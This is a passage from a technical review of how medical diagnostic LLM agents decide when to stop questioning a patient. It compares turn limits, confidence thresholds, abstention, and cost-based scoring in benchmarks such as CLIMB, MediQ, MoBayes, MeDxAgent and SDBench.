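A penalty for repetition should not also penalize long consultations. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 12 families in simulated online consultations and found that models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions. These models also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Zhu and colleagues caution that longer replies contain more medical claims, so asking more questions may not have caused the errors.

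### What happens when the limit is reached

When a consultation reaches the turn limit, testers can demand a diagnosis, count the case as a failure, or record an abstention. This choice affects the reported accuracy even if the model behaves identically.

Suppose a model diagnoses 60 of 100 patients before the turn limit and gets 42 of them right. The other 40 consultations reach the limit, and the model gets 12 of those right if the testers require a diagnosis.

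| Treatment at the limit | Right | Wrong or failed | Abstained | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced diagnosis | 54 | 46 | 0 | 54% of all cases |
| Failure | 42 | 58 | 0 | 42% of all cases |
| Abstention | 42 | 18 | 40 | 70% of diagnosed cases |

Forcing a diagnosis shows what the model can conclude from the evidence it has, but it also rewards guessing. Counting an unfinished case as a failure gives the model a reason to finish on time, but it gives the same score to a model that is one question short of the answer and one that has asked about the same pain for ten turns. Allowing the model to abstain avoids both problems, but it lets the model raise its reported accuracy by answering only easy cases, so readers also need to know the share of cases in which it gave a diagnosis.

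CLIMB uses forced diagnoses and makes it hard to abstain. If the doctor model writes its closing phrase followed by "none", the program continues the conversation and passes the reply to the simulated patient. If the program cannot parse the final answer at the turn limit, it scores that answer as an empty set.

Counting a consultation as a failure when it reaches the turn limit is easier to justify if few consultations come near the limit. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) describes a system that decides at every turn whether the evidence sufficiently supports a diagnosis, and asks another question if it does not. Annotators checked 45 of its evaluation dialogues, in which the simulated patient spoke 265 times, or about six times per dialogue. When consultations are this short, only those that had gone badly wrong would reach a limit of 50 turns. Counting the limit as a failure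 would be much harsher in Hx2Dx, where GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns and still got many diagnoses right.

The patient can also influence how long a consultation lasts. In TeleMedBench, the simulated patient has an agenda of questions to raise, facts to disclose and decisions to make, each with a trigger. The teaching cases have almost nine agenda items on average. A doctor model may have a firm diagnosis and still need to address a worry about radiation or change a follow-up plan, and it writes its clinical note only after the dialogue. The length of the conversation therefore doesn't show when the doctor model had enough evidence.

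### What a forced ending hides

A forced diagnosis at turn 20 shows only that the model had not stopped gathering evidence by then. It might have stopped at turn 21 or continued indefinitely. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it ended before the event being timed.

Censoring makes average consultation lengths hard to interpret. MedKGI's average of 9.1 turns could mean that the model stopped every consultation after about nine turns. It could also mean that a third of consultations reached the 20-turn limit without the model stopping, and that it stopped the rest very early, after about four turns.

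For this reason, testers should report the share of forced endings and give accuracy separately for forced and voluntary endings. *MeDxAgent* reports that 88.9% of endings were forced, which means the turn limit determined the length of most consultations and testers can learn very little from the results about the model's own stopping rule.

CLIMB's program also forces a final answer after three invalid replies in a row, and its log gives these consultations the same label as those that used up their questions. Anyone who counts the labels without checking the number of turns could mistake a formatting problem for a failure to stop.

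### How announcing the budget changes the stopping point

In CLIMB, the four open models stopped at a median of 8 to 14 questions in an earlier set of runs and 17 to 20 in the main evaluation, where they often asked all 20 questions they were allowed. Kesmen and colleagues told the models about this limit in both sets of runs but put the running count in different places. In the earlier runs, it was in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. In the main evaluation, it was on a new line after each of the patient's answers.

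A fresh reminder after every answer may encourage a model to use the questions it has left. But the two sets of runs also differed in other ways:

- The earlier counter gave only the number of questions asked, while the later one read "n of 20", which might make 20 look like a target.
- The earlier runs covered only 50 of the 200 cases for each number of coexisting conditions.
- The researchers carried out the two sets at different times.

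In the earlier runs, the researchers also made the models continue after they tried to stop, but this difference probably doesn't matter because the researchers first recorded where each model tried to stop. The counter is therefore the most likely cause, though only a test that changes just the counter's position could confirm this.

GPT-5.6 stopped at a median of seven questions in both runs. Both runs placed the counter after each answer, so they do not test whether the counter's position affects when the model stops.

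The longer consultations did not clearly lead to better diagnoses. Kesmen and colleagues report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong diagnoses or misses correct ones. Between the earlier runs and the main evaluation, the average score fell from 0.43 to 0.34 for Gemma-4 and from 0.40 to about 0.36 for GLM-5.3-Flash. It rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Qwen3.8-Flash and hardly changed for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The two sets of cases overlap only partly, so the smaller differences may mean little.

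GPT-5.6's median of seven also depends on the test setup. In a separate CLIMB experiment, it chose its questions from a menu of 49 instead of writing them. It again had a budget of 20 questions and could stop at any point, but had no running count. It used all 20 questions in 334 of 336 consultations and stopped after 19 in the other two. A simple decision tree with the same menu used an average of 10 questions for patients with one disease and 7.5 for patients with two, and was far more accurate.

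GPT-5.6 may have kept asking questions because the menu showed it everything it had not yet asked. The patients were also different, with only seven possible respiratory diseases, so the format may not explain the whole change. But GPT-5.6 usually stops at seven questions in one setting and almost never stops in the other, so a tester cannot measure its stopping habit in one setting and assume it holds in others.

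One alternative is to set a limit without telling the model. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by default in MT-InfoSeek, a set of problems in which the model has to ask for missing facts. The program ends the interaction after ten turns, a cap the researchers apply for consistency. They found that the cap made no significant difference to final sufficiency, which is whether the information held at the end determines the answer. Because the model cannot pace itself to a limit it does not know about, any earlier stop is more clearly its own decision. The drawback is that a model with a sensible plan for 12 questions is cut off without warning before the last two.

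Huang and colleagues also tested announced budgets, varying the number of turns and the questions allowed per turn. In logic puzzles and gene-regulation problems, final sufficiency generally rose with the number of turns. Spreading the same number of questions over several turns also often worked better than asking them all at once, probably because the model could use earlier answers to choose later questions. To check the effect of the turn budget, they repeated the gene-regulation test with four models and two other ways of answering the models' questions. More turns helped in 54 of 64 comparisons.

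School mathematics problems were an exception. The models did worse on these when they could ask for only one quantity per turn, because they often stopped too early and guessed the answer. Huang and colleagues connect this to the models' tendency to underestimate how much information is missing. A model that can ask for several quantities at once may get everything it needs in one request, but with one quantity per turn it has to decide after every answer whether to continue.

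## MediQ and later systems that stop at a confidence threshold

A system with a confidence threshold estimates after each answer how likely its leading diagnosis is to be right, and it stops asking questions once the estimate is high enough. A turn limit, by contrast, ends the consultation regardless of what the doctor model has learned. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark around the decision of when to stop, and several later systems use a version of the confidence threshold.

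### How MediQ decides whether to ask

MediQ turns multiple-choice exam questions into consultations. The doctor model receives the answer options and the opening of the case, and a simulated patient has the rest of the case. On each turn, the doctor model judges whether it is confident enough to choose an option. If not, it asks a question, adds the answer to its case information, and judges again. Li and colleagues call each decision to keep asking an abstention, whereas most later work uses the word for ending a consultation without a diagnosis.

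They compared several ways of obtaining the judgement:

- A single prompt tells the model to either ask or answer, so it never states its confidence.
- The model says yes or no when asked whether it is confident enough.
- The model gives a probability, which the program compares with a cut-off.
- The model rates its confidence on a five-point scale.

In some versions, the model also wrote out its reasons first or repeated the judgement several times to reduce the effect of any one odd reply.

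Simply telling the models of 2024 to ask questions made them less accurate. Having them rate their confidence in a separate step recovered the lost accuracy, but they were still less accurate than when given the full record. The recommended version combines the five-point scale with written reasons and repeated ratings. Those models are long out of date, and Huang and colleagues found a weakness in the cases, many of which can be answered from the opening information alone.

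*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with CLIMB, reports newer figures for the recommended version of MediQ. The researchers ran it with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on three sets of 100 cases. The model could choose to answer once its confidence reached 4 out of 5. The researchers scored each consultation that ran out of questions twice, once as a forced diagnosis and once as an abstention. The difference between the two scores shows how often the forced diagnoses were right.

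| Cases | Voluntary answers | Right among voluntary answers | Right among forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDxPlus, first patient simulator | 63 | 32 (51%) | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| DDxPlus, second patient simulator | 44 | 25 (57%) | 9 of 56 (16%) |
| AgentClinic exam cases | 44 | 37 (84%) | 19 of 56 (34%) |

The voluntary answers were right more often in every set, so the ratings helped separate stronger diagnoses from weaker ones. But answers rated 4 or more were correct 84% of the time on exam cases and only 51% of the time on one set from DDxPlus, a collection of synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases. A hospital that chose its threshold using one kind of case could get far more errors than it expected on another.

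### The same rule in a trained classifier

Researchers used probability cut-offs before they used language models as doctors. In *DxFormer*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on medical dialogues from Chinese health websites. One part of the network chooses which symptom to ask about, and another assigns a probability to each of 4 to 10 diseases. The questions end when the highest probability passes 0.99, or after ten turns.

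Earlier systems often made a diagnosis after asking about only one or two symptoms. DxFormer asked about six to nine on average and was more accurate. Chen and colleagues call their stopping criterion "simple and crude". When they lowered the confidence threshold from 1.0 to 0.9, consultations became shorter and accuracy fell. On the dataset with ten diseases, raising the turn limit from ten to more than 20 increased accuracy from 63% to about 70%.

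### An answer that comes after the threshold

A system that stops at a confidence threshold doesn't get the answers it would have received if it had continued. Suppose, for example, that a patient has a hot, swollen big toe, and the system stops because it is confident enough in its leading diagnosis, gout.

| Turn | New answer | Confidence in gout | Threshold of 0.80 | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
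| 1 | The pain began overnight | 0.60 | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | He has had two similar attacks | 0.82 | Stop | Ask |
| 3 | His uric acid level is high | 0.96 | | Stop |
| 4 | He has a fever and shaking chills | 0.71 | | |

Neither system learns about the fever, a sign that the joint may be infected. Gout is still the most likely diagnosis at turn 4, so if the man does have gout, both systems are scored as correct. But a physician who knew about the fever would want to rule out infection before treating him for gout, because an infection can quickly destroy the joint.

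The fall at turn 4 does not prove that 0.96 was too high. If that figure is accurate, 96 of every 100 such patients have gout, and the average confidence after the next question must also be 0.96. Any answers that lower it must be balanced by answers that raise it, and it cannot rise above 1. The share of patients whose next answer takes it down to 0.71 can therefore be at most:

(1 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14

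If testers let consultations continue past the threshold and saw confidence fall this much in 30% of them, they would know that the system had been overconfident at the threshold, even if they didn't have the correct diagnoses.

### MeDxAgent: stopping at 95% stated confidence

In the MeDxAgent system, one agent asks questions. After each turn, another agent reads the conversation and names three candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. The consultation ends when a diagnosis reaches 95, a threshold the researchers chose using 300 validation cases. If none has after 20 turns, the system gives the diagnosis with the highest confidence at that point.

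The instructions reserve scores of 95 and above for "definitive or pathognomonic evidence", meaning findings that establish the disease or occur in no other disease. A strong clinical picture with objective support gets 80 to 90. A score of 95 therefore partly describes the evidence, and may not mean the diagnosis will be right 95 times in 100.

The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 4,421 cases from five collections. On average across the collections, the simplest version of the system was right in 47.1% of cases, the full version in 57.4%, and the full-information baseline in 66.8%.

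To test the stopping rule, the researchers took an intermediate version, removed the threshold, and ran every consultation for 20 turns.

| Collection | Accuracy with the threshold (%) | Accuracy with 20 turns every time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (short case descriptions) | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| DiagnosisArena (journal case reports) | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 63.9 | 62.6 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 51.9 | 50.1 |
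| PubMed (journal case reports) | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Average | 51.7 | 51.6 |

With the threshold, consultations averaged 16.2 turns, almost four fewer than without it, and overall accuracy was no lower. *MeDxAgent* concludes that the stopping criterion is well calibrated and that consultations end once there is enough evidence.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of diagnoses that are right, and comparing average accuracy with and without the rule does not measure this. The extra turns also had little chance of helping, because the published totals imply that the simulated patient answered "I don't know" in about 77% of them. If further questions rarely produce evidence, almost any late stopping point will look about right.

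The effect also varied between collections, which the average doesn't show. On the PubMed case reports, accuracy rose by 2.8 points when the system always used 20 turns. A later version showed the same pattern, with no change on average and a gain of 3.3 points on PubMed. The threshold may therefore stop the system too early on these cases. The earlier version's gain on DiagnosisArena is less reliable, because the later version lost 2.6 points there.

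In another experiment, the questioning agent received the number of turns remaining and advice for each stage: ask broad questions early, gather objective findings in the middle, and save the most discriminating questions for the end. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.6%, but the advice could explain the whole gain. Consultations averaged 16.3 turns either way, probably because only the questioning agent received this information, while the diagnosing agent's confidence determined when to stop. In CLIMB, one model chose the questions and decided when to stop, and announcing the budget may have changed when it stopped.

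The same threshold can also produce different stopping points when the system presents the evidence differently. In one version, the diagnosing agent read a prose summary instead of the raw conversation. Average length rose from 16.0 to 19.2 turns, and accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.9%. The summary probably both helped GPT-4o interpret the evidence and made it more cautious. The extra turns are unlikely to explain the gain, because accuracy stayed at 52.8% when the version without the summary ran for all 20 turns.

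Pooling opinions had the opposite effect. When ten agents playing physicians from different specialties proposed diagnoses, consultations fell to 15.3 turns and accuracy to 51.1%. *MeDxAgent* attributes this to repeated predictions inflating confidence. Ten copies of one model that read the same conversation are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions.

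### MoBayes: a calculated probability and the option to abstain

MoBayes uses a language model only to phrase the questions and translate the patient's replies into findings. It does not prompt the model for a confidence estimate. A separate program updates the disease probabilities from a table of diseases and findings, much as Gorry's did in the 1960s, and chooses the question with the highest expected information gain.

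Patients often hedge, so each reply gets a weight c between 0 and 1. The program then uses this adjusted likelihood for each disease:

adjusted likelihood = c × P(answer given the disease) + (1 − c)

Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with one and 10% of patients with the other. A clear "yes" to fever has a weight of 1 and raises the probability of the first disease to 0.90. "I think so" has a weight of 0.5, which adjusts the likelihoods to 0.95 and 0.55 and raises the probability only to 0.63. A vague answer therefore leaves the program further from its threshold than a clear one.

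The program cannot stop before turn 12. From then on, it gives a diagnosis as soon as the leading probability reaches the threshold. If that has not happened by the maximum number of turns, it abstains. Kesmen and colleagues added the minimum because the early probabilities depend heavily on the opening complaint and on how common each disease is. A minimum of four turns would have revealed the fever in the gout example. However, a minimum also makes the program ask needless questions when a patient's diagnosis is clear from the start.

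The threshold controls a trade-off between accuracy and the share of patients who get a diagnosis. These are the results for 50 DDxPlus cases with two different language models handling the conversation:

| Threshold | GPT-5.4-nano: diagnosed (%) | GPT-5.4-nano: right among diagnosed (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: diagnosed (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: right among diagnosed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
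| 0 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 74 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 82 | 86 | 79 |
| 0.80 | 72 | 86 | 64 | 88 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 88 | 58 | 97 |

With GPT-5.4-nano, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.95 makes the system withhold a diagnosis from 18 patients, of whom it would have diagnosed 7 wrongly and 11 correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the same change withholds 12 wrong diagnoses and 9 correct ones, which is a much better result. Both systems use the same disease table and rules, so the difference comes from how well the language models handled the conversation.

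These figures measure abstention, not earlier stopping. The researchers ran each consultation to its end, then applied the thresholds to the final probabilities. A system that applied a threshold of 0.50 during the consultation might have stopped at turn 12 with less evidence and a different leading diagnosis.

A calculated probability can be wrong too. With GPT-5.4-nano, all 32 diagnoses at the 0.95 threshold had a probability of at least 0.95, but only 28 were right. If the probabilities were accurate, 32 such cases would average fewer than two errors. Four errors could still be chance, but there are two reasons to expect overconfidence. The program treats findings as independent once the disease is known, so it can count closely related symptoms as separate evidence. Its probabilities also depend on the symptoms it records, which can be wrong. Across six language models, about half of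 the 83 wrong diagnoses came from consultations in which the program had recorded more than two symptoms the patient did not have.

On DDxPlus, MoBayes also had an advantage over MediQ because its disease table came from about a million records in the same synthetic collection as the test patients. MoBayes diagnosed 82% and 81% of cases correctly on the two DDxPlus sets, compared with 43% and 34% for MediQ when it was forced to give a diagnosis. The AgentClinic exam cases have no such records, so a language model supplied the table. MoBayes got 70% of those cases right, about the same as the 71% for GPT-5.4-nano when instructed to reason step by step.

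### When abstaining is worthwhile

Whether it is worth withholding 11 correct diagnoses to avoid 7 wrong ones depends on what happens to the patients who get no diagnosis. It may be worthwhile if a specialist sees them the next day, but probably isn't if nobody else is available.

Let W be the loss from a wrong diagnosis, A the loss from abstaining, and p the probability that the leading diagnosis is right. If the system can't ask anything more, it should give a diagnosis when:

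(1 − p) × W < A, or p > 1 − A/W

If a wrong diagnosis costs 100 and a referral costs 20, the threshold should be 0.80. If the referral costs 5, it should be 0.95. For the man with the swollen toe, confidence in gout is 0.71 after the fourth answer, so the system should refer him in either case. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that developers should set thresholds according to the costs of errors, abstention and human review.

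This formula covers only the choice between diagnosing and abstaining. A system that can still ask questions should also consider how useful the next answer might be, as Gorry's program did. A fixed threshold doesn't account for this, so it can stop the system when one quick question might reveal a dangerous alternative diagnosis, or keep it asking when the patient has no more information to give.

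Language models can also abstain without a numerical threshold. In the MoBayes tests, a GPT-5.4 model working alone could decline to diagnose. It diagnosed 39 of 50 cooperative patients and got 25 right. When the simulated patients were distrustful and gave terse answers, it diagnosed only 18 but got 16 right. Kesmen and colleagues describe this as a collapse because their main score penalizes abstention as heavily as error. For patients who can easily see a physician, two wrong diagnoses and 32 referrals might be better than 14 wrong diagnoses and 11 referrals. MoBayes was a stronger alternative with the distrustful patients, diagnosing 48 and getting 42 right.

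### A poor belief or a poor decision

Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can answer too soon. Its confidence may not match how often it is right, or it may misjudge when to answer, seek more information or defer to someone else. These problems often occur together but need different remedies.

A model that is right in 70% of the cases where it states 95% confidence will stop too soon under a 95% threshold, even if it follows the rule perfectly. Developers could fix this by correcting its confidence against past results. Another model might state 60% confidence, be right 60% of the time, and still give a diagnosis when it could easily refer the patient. Its confidence is already accurate, so correcting it would change nothing, and the model instead needs a better rule for acting on that confidence.

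A good stopping signal also needs confidence that is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. A model that is right in 60% of cases could state 60% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. The MediQ ratings from GPT-5.4-nano did partly separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but the same rating meant different things in different sets of cases.

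Confidence also differs from sufficient evidence. The MedEVM benchmark shows the difference by marking the point at which the evidence settles the diagnosis. The opening complaint alone may make a common disease 95% likely without ruling out a rare and dangerous alternative. Stated confidence is therefore more useful as one input to a stopping rule than as proof of sufficient evidence. Developers who use it should check it on the kind of cases the system will handle, and again whenever they change the model, the prompt or the format of the evidence.

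### Answering when no option is correct

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models abstain when they should. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and removed the correct option from half of them. Five models could choose an answer or abstain, and were not told which questions had been changed. A second prompt, the safety prompt, instructed them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

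The table gives the share of altered questions on which each model chose a wrong option instead of abstaining. All five models now have successors.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt (%) | MedQA, safety prompt (%) | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt (%) | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 | 53 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 | 68 | 47 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 | 73 | 34 |
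| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 | 74 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 | 82 | 66 |

On average, the models committed to a wrong answer in about 70% of cases with the ordinary prompt and about 48% with the safety prompt. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option. For the other four models, the safety prompt prevented many wrong answers and lowered accuracy on those questions by only about one percentage point, although they still answered about half of the altered questions.

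Handler and colleagues call these wrong answers premature closure, but their test measures whether a model commits to an answer when it can't ask for more evidence. The altered questions also contain as much evidence as the originals, so a model might work out the right diagnosis, find that it isn't listed, and choose the nearest option because exam questions nearly always include the correct answer. That is a failure to abstain, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would stop a consultation too soon. Each reply also had to include a confidence between 0 and 1, so the data could help separate poor beliefs from poor decisions.

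In a part of the study closer to a consultation, the models replied to 861 health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians, and this time they could ask for clarification. When important context was missing but nothing suggested danger, they answered without seeking it in 73% to 96% of cases. When the missing context came with signs of urgency, they gave advice without appropriately directing the patient to urgent care in only 5% to 36%. The models seemed to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information. In a longer consultation, such a model could stop early with a patient whose first answers sound harmless. However, this test scored only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show whether a model that asked a question would have stopped at the right point.

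## SDBench: paying for each question and test

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in June 2025, assigns a cost to the evidence a model gathers. A fixed confidence threshold, by contrast, is the same whether the next piece of evidence is a cheap blood count or a biopsy. The benchmark uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor model chooses when to commit to a diagnosis, and the researchers record whether the diagnosis was right and how much the visits and tests cost.

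The journal chose these cases because they were difficult and useful for teaching. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a rare tumour.

### The gatekeeper

Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model (o4-mini), called the gatekeeper, then plays the patient. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only when a request covers it. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

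The gatekeeper generates any results missing from the published case, so a doctor model can obtain evidence that no real record contains. In one published transcript, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. After 15 questions, the leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. A blood test for IgG4 came back normal, and Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder, became the leading diagnosis. A biopsy then showed the foamy cells expected in that disease.

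Anyone who stopped after the questions would probably have named a disease that the later evidence contradicted. But the gatekeeper had invented both the IgG4 result and the biopsy report, and invented results have to fit the rest of the case. A well-chosen test may therefore give a more conclusive diagnosis in SDBench than in a hospital.

### How SDBench prices and grades a consultation

A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions and requests for examination findings. The visit ends when the doctor model orders a test. A language model translates each order into standard billing codes, and the program looks up their prices in a 2023 list from a large US health system. This works for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimates the price of the rest.

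Suppose a doctor model asks eight questions, orders a $100 blood test, asks two more questions, orders a $1,000 scan and gives its diagnosis. The two rounds of questions count as two visits at $300 each, and the tests cost $1,100, for a total of $1,700. Asking all ten questions at the start would have saved $300. Asking another 40 questions during either visit would have added nothing to the total, even if the model was stuck in an inquiry loop. The charges therefore discourage excessive testing much more than excessive questioning.

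Another language model, o3, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 using a rubric written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. A diagnosis that names the right disease but misses a minor detail gets a 4, because the patient's care would stay largely the same. One that names the right type of disease but makes a major error about its cause or location gets a 3. A doctor model therefore doesn't have to pay for a test that would only make the disease's name more precise. The grade does not depend on whether the doctor model had evidence for its answer.

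Nori and colleagues plot each diagnostician's accuracy against its average cost per case. A diagnostician is on the line called the Pareto frontier if every more accurate one costs more and every cheaper one is less accurate.

### Physicians, single models and MAI-DxO

The researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another proposes up to three tests at a time. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper alternatives and can veto poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or, if its certainty is above a threshold, gives a diagnosis.

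These are the 2025 results, and the average spending per correct diagnosis is calculated from the other two columns. Newer language models have been released since then.

| Diagnostician | Accuracy (%) | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 | 78.6 | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9 | $2,396 | $3,000 |
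| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5 | $7,184 | $8,400 |

The budgeted version of MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 alone and cost 70% less. It also cost about 20% less than the physicians. Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, gives 85.5% as the best result. That figure came from the ensemble, which cost more than twice as much as the physicians.

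Among single models, the more accurate ones tended to spend more. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the rest. But o3 evidently didn't need to spend $7,850 per case to reach 79% accuracy, since the budgeted panel did as well with the same model for much less.

The instructions may explain part of the saving. The single models were instructed to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost, while MAI-DxO had a panel member whose job was to save money. A fairer comparison would also give o3 the prices and ask it to avoid needless tests.

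Without a budget, MAI-DxO solved ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gains in accuracy were significant for every other model tested except o4-mini, and averaged 11 percentage points across models.

### The variants as a test of stopping

MAI-DxO has five variants, which run on the same model and differ in how much evidence they can gather:

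- Instant Answer gives a diagnosis from the opening sentences alone.
- Question Only can ask questions but cannot order tests, so each case costs $300.
- Budgeted keeps a running total of costs against a maximum, and can cancel tests after seeing their prices.
- No Budget has the full panel but no spending limit or cost tracking.
- Ensemble runs several No Budget panels independently, and a further panel chooses the final diagnosis.

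Instant Answer comes closest to a pure test of early stopping, because it only removes the rest of the consultation. The other comparisons change more than the stopping point. A budget can make the panel stop earlier, but the panel may instead replace an expensive scan with a cheap blood test and continue for just as long. The ensemble gathers more evidence and combines several opinions, and either could explain its higher accuracy.

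One of the researchers' examples shows how asking about the right possibility early can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, confirmed the poisoning with a toxicology test, and spent $795.

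A smaller experiment is more relevant to stopping. In the main experiments, MAI-DxO could order several tests at once and see the results together. On the 56 most recent cases, the researchers also limited it to one question or test at a time. Accuracy was 83.9% both ways, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. MAI-DxO could reconsider after each result, so it probably skipped tests that earlier results had made unnecessary. Nori and colleagues still used batches for the main results because patients and laboratories usually benefit from doing several tests together.

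The variants can also show how much accuracy extra spending buys. Without a budget, MAI-DxO solved six more cases than with one, at an extra cost of $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. To decide whether that is worthwhile, let W be the loss from a wrong diagnosis in dollars, and add it to the cost of the evidence:

average total loss = average cost + (1 − accuracy) × W

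With the figures in the table, the budgeted version has the lowest total loss if W is below about $85,500, and the ensemble has the lowest if W is higher. The No Budget version never has the lowest loss. These figures are rough because the ensemble solved only 17 more cases than the budgeted version, and the formula treats all wrong diagnoses as equally harmful.

### What a price leaves out

Every needless test raises the cost, so cost is a useful measure of delayed stopping, which barely affects accuracy. Cost is much less useful for detecting a premature stop. Suppose two doctor models are given the case of the woman with the bleeding throat. One orders a scan and a biopsy and diagnoses the tumour correctly, while the other guesses the same tumour after a few questions. Both are right, but the guesser has spent only $300, so SDBench would rank it higher on this case alone.

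A habitual guesser should lose accuracy over many cases, so the researchers need to report both accuracy and cost. Combining them into a single ratio would hide the guessing again. A system that guessed after one $300 visit and was right 20% of the time would spend $1,500 per correct diagnosis, half as much as the budgeted MAI-DxO, while getting four out of five patients wrong.

One remedy is to compare costs only when the investigation was adequate. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of written cases in English and Polish, counts the costs of a plausible diagnosis only if the model's recommended examinations received a perfect score. Otherwise, a model could look economical by leaving out necessary tests.

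A price list also omits discomfort, the risks of invasive tests, waiting times, and local availability, all of which Nori and colleagues mention. A cheap test can be a poor choice if the patient may deteriorate before the result arrives, and a needle biopsy can be more dangerous than a scan at the same price. Prices also vary between countries and hospitals, so the cheapest way to reach a diagnosis in SDBench may not be the cheapest elsewhere.

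*PRICE*, a framework for choosing tests for rare diseases, accounts for waiting time and quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. One of its genetic tests costs about $870 and takes two weeks, but SDBench would record only the cost.

The harm from a missed disease doesn't appear in the cost either. If a doctor model diagnoses an infection when the patient has a tumour, and stops there, SDBench does not charge for the useless treatment, the return visit, or the harm from the tumour's growth in the meantime. It counts the diagnosis as wrong, but missing a cancer lowers accuracy only as much as missing a harmless condition. Gorry's program could treat these errors differently because it had a separate loss for each one.

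### Criticism of the physician comparison and the cases

The 21 physicians worked in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They used the same gatekeeper through a text chat and worked alone without search engines, language models or other online medical information. On average they asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and spent 11.8 minutes per case. The most accurate physician was right in 41% of cases.

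Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that these artificial conditions remove much of the complexity of clinical practice. The SDBench researchers reply that the cases are online, so physicians with a search engine could have looked up the answers. They also acknowledge that physicians normally consult colleagues and refer difficult cases to specialists.

SDBench has no option to refer a patient, which matters when interpreting the point at which the physicians stopped. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer may be right to stop testing and send the patient to an oncologist. In SDBench, that doctor has to keep ordering specialist tests or name a disease. The researchers also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to stop early even though there was no time limit.

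The costs are not directly comparable either. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The physicians also worked one request at a time. When MAI-DxO worked that way on the same 56 cases, it spent $3,991 per case, compared with the physicians' $2,963, but it was right about four times as often.

Other critics focused on the choice of cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether the test rewards finding rare diseases ("zebras" in medical slang) over recognising common ones. In posts reproduced by New Savanna (2025), the physician Dominic Ng objected that the test included no healthy patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false positives, and that they don't know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions.

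SDBench includes no healthy patients, which is a major gap in a test of when a model stops investigating. If every patient has a serious or unusual disease, further investigation will often be useful. In general practice, a doctor often has to decide that a headache needs no scan, and a model that performs well in SDBench might order one anyway.

### Newer results and reruns

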